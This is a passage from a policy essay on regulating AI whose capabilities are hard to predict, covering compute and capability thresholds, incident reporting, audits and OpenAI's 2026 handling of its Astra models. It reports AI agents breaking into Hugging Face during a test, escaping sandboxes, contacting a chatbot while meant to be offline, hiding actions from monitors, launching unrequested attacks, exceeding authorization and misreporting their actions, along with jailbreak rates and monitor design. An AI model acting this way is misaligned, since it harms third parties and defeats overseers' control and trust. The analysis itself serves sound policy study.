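Testing takes up some of the warning time. RAND's study of whether language models helped people plan biological attacks came out almost a year after GPT-4 did. A similar delay would cut 15 months of warning to about three. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that companies' internal systems are more capable than the ones outsiders can test, and that some models behave differently when they recognise a test. An ability that appears without a measurable precursor would give no warning.

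Suppose a trigger works in time in only half of cases, and when it fails, the country pays for the preparation and also suffers the full harm. If gains are rapid, the average cost of preparing then rises from 60 to 135. Preparing is the cheapest policy only when the chance of rapid gains is between about 13% and 17%, instead of between 7% and 50%.

Governments can improve these odds by responding faster. If a regulator already has the power to tighten a rule within six months, the measured ability will grow only 2.8-fold before the change takes effect, even at the fast rate. But elected legislators would then have less control over each decision.

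Governments could also try to slow AI development. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published "We Must Pace the Frontier", which calls for outside evaluators inside AI companies, industry coordination on the speed of progress, and global cooperation. The news agency ANI reported that OpenAI's Sam Altman agreed on the need for pacing. According to ETV Bharat, Meta's Mark Zuckerberg implied that the industry as a whole didn't need to slow down.

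If pacing lengthened the doubling time from 4 months to 7, a 24-month law would face an 11-fold change instead of a 64-fold one. That would be a large gain only if governments used the time and companies outside the agreement didn't catch up. Pacing would also delay the benefits of better models. The leading companies could profit from limits that protect their lead, which is a good reason to have outsiders check compliance.

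### How much evidence should a rule require?

Rishi Bommasani and sixteen co-authors argued in *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy* (2024) that governments should require a high standard of evidence for risks before adopting "highly committal" policies. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell replied in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) that too high a standard can prevent governments from getting the evidence they need.

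Their main reason is that the existing evidence is incomplete in a predictable way. Companies choose what to disclose. When Microsoft's Bing chatbot threatened users in 2023, the company fixed the problem but never published a report on its cause. Some harms are also much harder to measure than others, and there is no data on disasters that have never happened.

Casper and colleagues give the example of the space shuttle Challenger, which completed nine missions before it broke apart on the tenth. Nine successes are weak evidence of safety, because a shuttle with a 7% chance of disaster on every flight would still have about an even chance of completing nine in a row.

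They also compare calls for more evidence about AI with the tobacco and fossil fuel industries' use of scientific doubt to delay regulation. They point out that five of Bommasani's co-authors had industry affiliations that the article didn't disclose. That criticism is fair, but it doesn't show that the article's argument is wrong.

The two sides agree more than this exchange suggests. Bommasani's group also wanted incident reporting and more testing, and asked governments to look into transparency requirements. Casper and colleagues want governments to adopt rules that produce evidence, such as requirements to document and report risks, before they restrict what companies can build. It makes sense to demand strong evidence for a rule that is costly and hard to reverse, and much less for one meant to find out what is happening.

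*Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (2026) describes "information capture", in which companies gain control over a regulator's decisions through the volume and complexity of the information they supply. A government that requires companies to submit long safety reports therefore also needs staff who can tell whether the reports are right.

### What if people mean different things by AI?

The policy analyst Dean Ball, who worked on the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, thinks people often disagree about policy because they have different technologies in mind. In *How I Approach AI Policy*, written in 2025, he distinguishes "really good LLMs" from future systems that could pursue goals over long periods and learn from experience as people do. He thinks existing laws and institutions can adapt to the first, but that the second might require changes to almost every institution. He guessed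 that such systems would first appear between 2029 and 2035, though he would not have been very surprised by an earlier date.

Ball wants strong evidence before he supports a costly rule, because regulation tends to lock in the assumptions behind it. He opposed a 2024 California safety bill partly for this reason, but said publicly that he would change his mind if models learned to reflect on their work and correct their mistakes. When OpenAI released its reasoning model o1, he tested it for a few weeks and decided it met his condition. A year later he supported the bill's successor.

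This is a good example of a trigger, because Ball said beforehand what evidence would change his mind and then acted on it. One problem with waiting is that, at the fast doubling rate, AI's measured ability grows eightfold in a year. A reader of his essay argued that waiting may also make good policy harder to pass, since Ball himself expects AI politics to become cruder and more populist.

Narayanan and Kapoor are less worried about timing because they expect AI to spread slowly. Companies have to build products and reorganise work before a new ability affects the economy. This is a reasonable argument for patience about jobs, but it is much weaker when applied to deliberate misuse because, as Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge in their 2026 essay, attackers don't have to wait for organisations to adopt AI.

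Narayanan and Kapoor rely on resilience to deal with misuse, meaning the capacity to withstand harm and recover from it. Software that finds security flaws far faster than people can has been freely available for years, and defenders used it to make their systems safer. They don't expect society to adapt to AI as easily by default, because many schools, hospitals and power grids are poorly defended. They also admit that the American government has done little to strengthen those defenses. A president acting alone can restrict a few companies, but resilience requires many agencies to spend money and work together.

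### Which measures work in both futures?

Ball, Narayanan and Kapoor all favour "no regret" measures, which they expect to be useful whatever happens to AI. *AI Is Not Normal Technology*, a critique of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay, gives this idea some support. Its author thinks their policy conclusions may be correct, but for nearly the opposite reason, that AI is unlike earlier technologies.

The table applies this test to four of the measures they and others have proposed, and to two more controversial ones.

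| Measure | If progress stalls | If progress accelerates |
|---|---|---|
| Incident reporting and protection for whistleblowers | Reveals everyday harms | Helps, but may come too late |
| Government experts who test models | Can check products already in use | Give some warning, but may miss abilities |
| Screening orders for synthetic DNA | Hinders attacks planned without AI | Hinders one step of an AI-assisted attack |
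| Better computer security for hospitals and power grids | Protects against today's hackers | Helps, but attackers improve too |
| Encouraging open-weight models | Increases competition and research | Could spread dangerous abilities permanently |
| Licences for the most powerful models | Protect large companies for little benefit | Let a government stop a dangerous release |

The first four measures are "no regret" because they are useful in both futures, but they still cost money. Money spent on AI testers can't be spent on nurses, so a government has to decide how much to spend on each measure. The case is strongest for DNA screening and hospital security, which would be worth having even if nobody had invented language models.

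Measures that pass the test may still not be enough. In the British Take-Off scenario, AI systems that don't follow human intentions pose severe risks, and even a good reporting system would mainly record damage after it happened. A government that takes this possibility seriously needs to prepare stronger measures and set triggers that leave enough time to use them.

Whether governments should favour open-weight models or licences depends on how AI develops. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend cautiously promoting open models for now and being ready to change course. But a government can't retrieve a model that people around the world have already downloaded, while it can repeal a licensing law, though the companies the law protects may resist. That is a reason to decide on open release one generation of models at a time, after testing each for dangerous abilities, both as released and after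 the kind of fine-tuning that anyone who downloads it could do.

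## How do existing rules cope with unknown capabilities?

Lawmakers and AI companies have had to write rules for models whose abilities nobody could predict. Some rules apply to any model above a set amount of training compute, and others apply when tests find a dangerous ability. A third group, which includes requirements for incident reports and audits, doesn't require predicting abilities. Each approach depends on what people can find out about a model and how soon.

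### Why lawmakers chose compute

The European Union's AI Act, passed in 2024, puts extra duties on developers of general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk". *Article 51* of the Act presumes that a model has "high impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The developer then has to test the model, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents and keep it secure.

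California and New York set a threshold ten times higher, covering models that took more than 10²⁶ operations to train. California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The heaviest duties in both laws apply only to companies with yearly revenue above $500 million.

The main advantage of compute is that a developer knows it before training begins. At Chinchilla's ratio of 20 tokens per parameter, a model reaches the European threshold at about 290 billion parameters and 5.8 trillion tokens, and the American one at about 910 billion parameters and 18 trillion tokens. A regulator can check a developer's figure against the number of chips, their speed and how long they ran.

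Large training runs are also expensive, so a compute threshold spares small developers. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) estimated that a 10²⁵ FLOP run cost tens of millions of euros and noted that only a handful of companies were building such models.

A single compute threshold can identify the models that need attention only if danger follows compute closely. That is doubtful, because compute predicts loss much better than it predicts particular abilities. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) quotes a critic, Hooker, who calls fixed thresholds "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk".

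### How a fixed threshold drifts

As algorithmic efficiency improves, developers can build more capable models without crossing a fixed computing threshold. The table uses some of the published estimates of the yearly gain to project how many operations will be needed for an ability that now takes 10²⁵. The last column assumes one advanced chip running at a peak speed of a thousand trillion operations per second.

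| Yearly gain in efficiency | Reduction after three years | Compute then needed | Time on one chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 10²⁵ | 317 years |
| 3 times | 27 times | 3.7 × 10²³ | 12 years |
| 6 times | 216 times | 4.6 × 10²² | 18 months |
| 60 times | 216,000 times | 4.6 × 10¹⁹ | 13 hours |

The highest estimate includes distillation, so it may not apply to new abilities. But even if the threefold estimate is right, a company could soon build a model with the abilities that worried lawmakers and stay far below the threshold. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could lose the power to restrain AI, concludes that they would have to keep lowering the threshold. If a single consumer chip were ever enough to train a catastrophically dangerous model, controlling compute would probably stop working altogether.

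Epoch AI estimates that the compute used in the largest training runs grows fivefold a year. At that rate, the largest runs will use 125 times as much compute in three years. Bertin Martens of Bruegel, a Brussels research institute, expects hundreds of models to pass 10²⁵ FLOP within a few years and doesn't know how the Commission will supervise them all, according to *歐盟AI法規面臨競爭與企業出走壓力 智庫籲重審標準*, an article on the Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網.

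These two trends require opposite changes to the threshold. After three years, the EU would have to raise it to about 1.25 × 10²⁷ to keep covering only the most advanced models, but lower it to 3.7 × 10²³ to keep covering the same ability, even at the slowest rate in the table. The first figure is nearly 3,400 times the second. The Commission has said that it may update the threshold so that it continues to single out the most advanced models. That makes sense if the main worry is an entirely new ability, but it gives no protection against a known dangerous ability that comes to need less compute.

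### Post-training and inference

Both state laws count the compute that a developer later uses for fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other major changes, as Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) and National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* explain. If a company pre-trains a model with 6 × 10²⁵ operations and then uses the same number for reinforcement learning, the total is 1.2 × 10²⁶, so the laws apply.

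This does little about ordinary fine-tuning, which typically takes less than 1% of pre-training compute, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*. Fine-tuning a model trained with 9 × 10²⁵ operations would raise its total only to about 9.1 × 10²⁵, even if it gave the model a dangerous skill.

*Beyond Training* (2026) compared existing thresholds and found that all of them count only training compute, not inference compute. In the paper's example, an ability that takes 10²⁶ training operations in a model that answers in a single pass might take only 10²⁴ in one that reasons at length or tries many answers. That is a tenth of the European threshold and a hundredth of the American one. These figures are illustrative, and MIRI estimated a smaller saving, about tenfold, on science and mathematics tests.

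*A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) proposes a combined measure that adds the logarithms of training and inference compute, each with its own weight. If the weights were equal, a hundred times more inference would make up for a hundred times less training. The measure might describe a system's abilities better, but a developer can't know before training how long customers will let the model reason, so compute would lose much of its usefulness as a trigger if the threshold combined the two.

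### Who can change the threshold?

European law requires the Commission to amend the thresholds when necessary, for example because algorithms or hardware have improved. The Commission does this without a new law, through a delegated act that takes effect unless the European Parliament or the member states object.

The compute threshold is a first guess that the Commission can revise on better evidence. The Act, as reproduced on the website of the law firm Mishcon de Reya, allows the Commission to designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent, either on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel. A company whose model is above the threshold can try to show that the model's abilities pose no systemic risk, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025).

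Carey (2025), in *Regulating Uncertainty*, argues that the Act turns the uncertainty about these models into a flexible legal category instead of resolving it. Companies can fairly criticize this because they can't tell exactly what will count as systemic risk. But a precise definition would need a complete list of dangerous abilities, which nobody can write.

Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce these duties by evaluating models, restricting their access to the European market and fining developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, according to Stan's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026). The duties for general-purpose models already apply, but *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (Legal 500, 2026) notes that the EU has postponed its separate rules for "high-risk" uses, such as recruitment, until December 2027 or later.

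California has less room to adjust. The California Legislature's *California SB 53* (2025) requires the state's Department of Technology to recommend changes to the law's definitions every year from 2027, but legislators would have to adopt them. Legislators accepted in the law's findings that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may one day pose a catastrophic risk and need another law. An earlier bill, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have been more flexible. Under the version in the California State Assembly's *SB 1047* analysis, a new state agency would have set the compute threshold from 2027.

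### If this ability appears, then these safeguards apply

A capability threshold depends on what a model can do. A company describes a dangerous ability in advance, chooses tests for it, and promises particular safeguards if a model has it. The company doesn't have to predict when the ability will appear or how large a model will have it, but it still has to think of the ability, test for it well, and stop if the safeguards aren't ready.

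Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, published in 2023, sorted models into safety levels based on those for laboratories that handle dangerous microbes. Anthropic promised to pause if a model reached a level before the matching safeguards were in place. In May 2025 the company had not established that Claude Opus 4 could help people make biological or chemical weapons, but it released the model with stricter safeguards because it could no longer rule this out.

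Version 3.0 of the policy took effect on 24 February 2026. Semafor reported that Anthropic had dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, and would no longer pause unless it had a significant lead over competitors. The new version relies on published safety plans and risk reports. One argument for the change is that a developer that pauses alone may fall behind a less careful one. But the change also makes Anthropic's response to a dangerous ability depend partly on its competitors' progress, which it cannot learn by testing its own model.

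OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, also from 2023, has two main levels, High and Critical. A model reaches the Critical level in cybersecurity if it can either find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended, critical systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets when given only a general goal.

### The case of GPT-6 Astra

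On 7 August 2026, after a few days of internal tests, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber abilities in Astra, a model it was still developing. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) describes the evidence as preliminary, but the company paused internal work with Astra that didn't meet stricter security requirements and monitored every use of the model as an agent. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) suggests this might be the first public case of a leading developer slowing a model specifically because of cyber concerns.

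OpenAI spent the next three and a half weeks gathering better evidence. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known security flaws into working attacks. But the model might have seen the answers in its training data, so OpenAI built a new test from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently. All 20 were in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), Astra did much better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and used two previously unknown flaws.

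Experts also tested Astra on a well-defended browser and operating system. It built an attack that took control of a computer when the browser opened a file, and another that gave an ordinary user full control of the operating system. On 1 September OpenAI designated Astra its first Critical model. Two days later, the company began releasing it with limits on advanced cybersecurity work.

This decision still took judgement, because the definition of Critical refers to "many" well-defended systems, while the main examples OpenAI described came from a browser and an operating system. OpenAI was right not to demand complete proof, since a false alarm would have caused some delay, while underestimating the model could have left a dangerous system with weak safeguards. But false alarms also inconvenience users. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports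 that Astra's safeguards may interrupt legitimate work, including tasks unrelated to cybersecurity.

OpenAI also wrote the definition, judged the evidence and decided that its own safeguards were good enough for release. An outsider with no commercial interest in the model might have decided differently.

### What can the tests miss?

A model that fails every test of an ability may still have it. A model with a 14% chance of succeeding at an attack would fail 20 independent attempts in a row about 5% of the time. At that rate, an attacker who could run it 1,000 times would expect 140 successes.

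Safeguards are also hard to judge from average results, because an attacker may need only one attempt to succeed. In OpenAI's tests of attempts to trick the model into giving forbidden help, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If each attempt independently had an 8.5% chance of success, an attacker who tried ten different tricks would have a 59% chance of getting past Astra's refusals at least once. OpenAI also uses programs that detect misuse and can block accounts.

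Results also depend on the situation testers choose. OpenAI set traps to see whether a model would attack the surrounding computers instead of doing its assigned task. Without its usual safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to do so in 56% of the tests, while Astra never did. The UK's AI Security Institute used a different simulation, in which a model could tamper with software that others would install. The Next Web reported that, with OpenAI's cyber safeguards switched off, Astra completed an attack nobody had asked for in 29.2% of these runs and GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3%.

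Both results can be correct, because training a model to behave well in one kind of situation may not change what it does in another. The LessWrong post *GPT-6 Astra the system card alignment and what comes next* makes the related criticism that scores on everyday tasks don't justify broad conclusions about a model's alignment (whether it acts as its developers intend).

Finally, a model can cause harm without reaching the threshold. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Astra was not involved, and OpenAI had not designated any earlier model Critical. OpenAI accepted in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it needed an approach beyond its current framework.

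### Rules that need no prediction

Governments can also require companies to report incidents that have already happened, so nobody has to predict which ability will cause them. California gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident. New York will give them 72 hours, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

Reporting an incident still depends on someone noticing it. According to Infobae's *Nueva York exigirá a OpenAI y Anthropic informar en 72 horas* (2026), New York's 72-hour reporting period starts when a company determines that an incident occurred, or knows facts that make this reasonable to believe. The attack on Hugging Face took place between 11 and 13 July, but according to OpenAI's technical report, the company discovered on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible. Under a rule like New York's, the deadline might have been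 ten days or more after the attack.

**Disclosure.** Large developers in both states must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks. Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* summarises these as "foreseeable and material" risks, such as killing or seriously injuring 50 or more people or causing at least $1 billion in damage. The word "foreseeable" is a weakness, since a company has no duty to plan for an ability that nobody could have foreseen. New York will also require quarterly summaries of the risks from models a company uses internally. These are useful because the attack on Hugging Face happened during a test, not through a product. OpenAI's *Pacing our model development* says the company has asked California to go further and require monitoring during training and evaluation.

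**Audits.** Illinois has passed a similar law, SB 315, which takes effect at the start of 2027. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* notes that the Illinois law adds independent audits of safety compliance. An auditor doesn't need to know anything about the next model to find that a company never installed the monitoring it promised. But a company can comply fully with a bad plan, so the usefulness of a compliance audit depends on the rules it checks.

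**Evaluators inside companies.** Amodei's September essay called for outside evaluators to work within AI companies. In *Anthropic's Dario Amodei says the AI industry must slow down*, Constantin (2026) points out that much of what he wanted had already become law in Europe in August 2025. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, had such access in a pilot review at OpenAI and found several weaknesses, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the reviewers it had fixed the flaws that affected its production safeguards, but according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), they had not verified this.

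**Liability and fines.** A government can make companies pay for harm and let them work out how to prevent it. This leaves prediction to the people who know the most about the model, but it works poorly for very large disasters. A company with assets of $10 billion that causes $100 billion of harm can pay for only a tenth of it, so it has too little reason to be careful. Fines for breaking reporting rules can also be small relative to a company's revenue. New York can fine a company up to $1 million for a first violation, which is at most 0.2% of yearly revenue for any company subject to the law's heaviest duties. The European maximum for a company with a turnover of €20 billion would be €600 million, or 3%.

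### Pauses based on observed behaviour

OpenAI made several of its most important safety decisions of 2026 in response to what its models had done, rather than to a forecast. After the attack on Hugging Face, it stopped running its leading models on research computers wherever they could execute code or reach the internet. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release, and kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August.

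OpenAI then expanded its monitoring. Programs now examine a model's internal activity at every token and pass anything suspicious to more thorough checks. If an alert suggests that a model has crossed a critical security boundary, staff have 30 minutes to confirm that it is a false alarm, and are expected to stop the work if they can't. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds about 20% to the cost of the computation it covers.

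The new system faced a real test on 20 September, when an agent in training that was supposed to work offline found a way to contact a public chatbot. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that the monitor raised an alert after 15 minutes and that OpenAI stopped the run about two and a half hours later. The monitor worked as planned, but if this alert belonged to the most serious class, the human response took far longer than the company's rule allows.

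OpenAI paused again, this time stopping training, evaluation and other uses of tools with its most capable models. During the pause, it had teams of agents try to escape from their restricted environments. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings* reports that the agents found previously unknown flaws in open-source software and reached the internet. After fixing these flaws, OpenAI resumed training on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began.

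On 28 September the company also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for release in October, because of the model's behaviour rather than a new ability. Rai's *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (2026) reports that the model sometimes went beyond what users had authorized and didn't always report its actions accurately. It did worse than its predecessor on two safety evaluations, according to The Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*, although OpenAI had made it less likely to give up on difficult tasks. That persistence may be part of the problem, since a model that keeps trying is also more likely to do something it shouldn't.

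These decisions show that a developer can respond within days to behaviour it didn't predict, but they were voluntary and brief. If METR's time horizon doubles every four months, it grows by only about 8% in two weeks. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) quotes Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, who argued that the length of a pause matters less than whether a company takes enough time to meet a reasonable safety standard. The article adds that nothing guarantees OpenAI or Anthropic will take that time.

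### How the three approaches fail

| | Compute threshold | Capability threshold | Reporting, audits and liability |
|---|---|---|---|
| What people must know in advance | How danger relates to compute | Which abilities are dangerous and how to test for them | What counts as an incident and who must report it |
| When it takes effect | Before or during training | Once there is a model to test | Mostly after a failure, though audits can find weaknesses earlier |
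| If models plateau | Covers more and more ordinary models as compute gets cheaper | Costs little beyond the tests | Adds paperwork but still reveals everyday failures |
| If models leap ahead | Misses dangerous models that used little compute | Misses abilities nobody tested, or finds them too late | The first warning may be a disaster |

If capabilities plateau, compute thresholds look worst, because companies would face duties meant for the frontier when building models that no longer surprise anyone. If capabilities leap suddenly, incident reporting looks weaker, because it can help prevent a disaster only after an earlier one has been reported. Capability thresholds do better in both cases if the tests are good, and the Astra case suggests that tests can be good enough to prompt action before release. But these thresholds depend on someone testing the right ability while the model is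 still inside the company.

Lawmakers can combine these approaches, but the weaknesses of one can then affect another. New York's RAISE Act, for example, uses compute to decide which developers must report incidents. A company whose largest model used 5 × 10²⁵ operations will have no duty under it to report that an agent escaped, however serious the escape. Reporting costs a developer little, so a legislature could require it at a much lower compute threshold and reserve the higher one for expensive duties such as audits.
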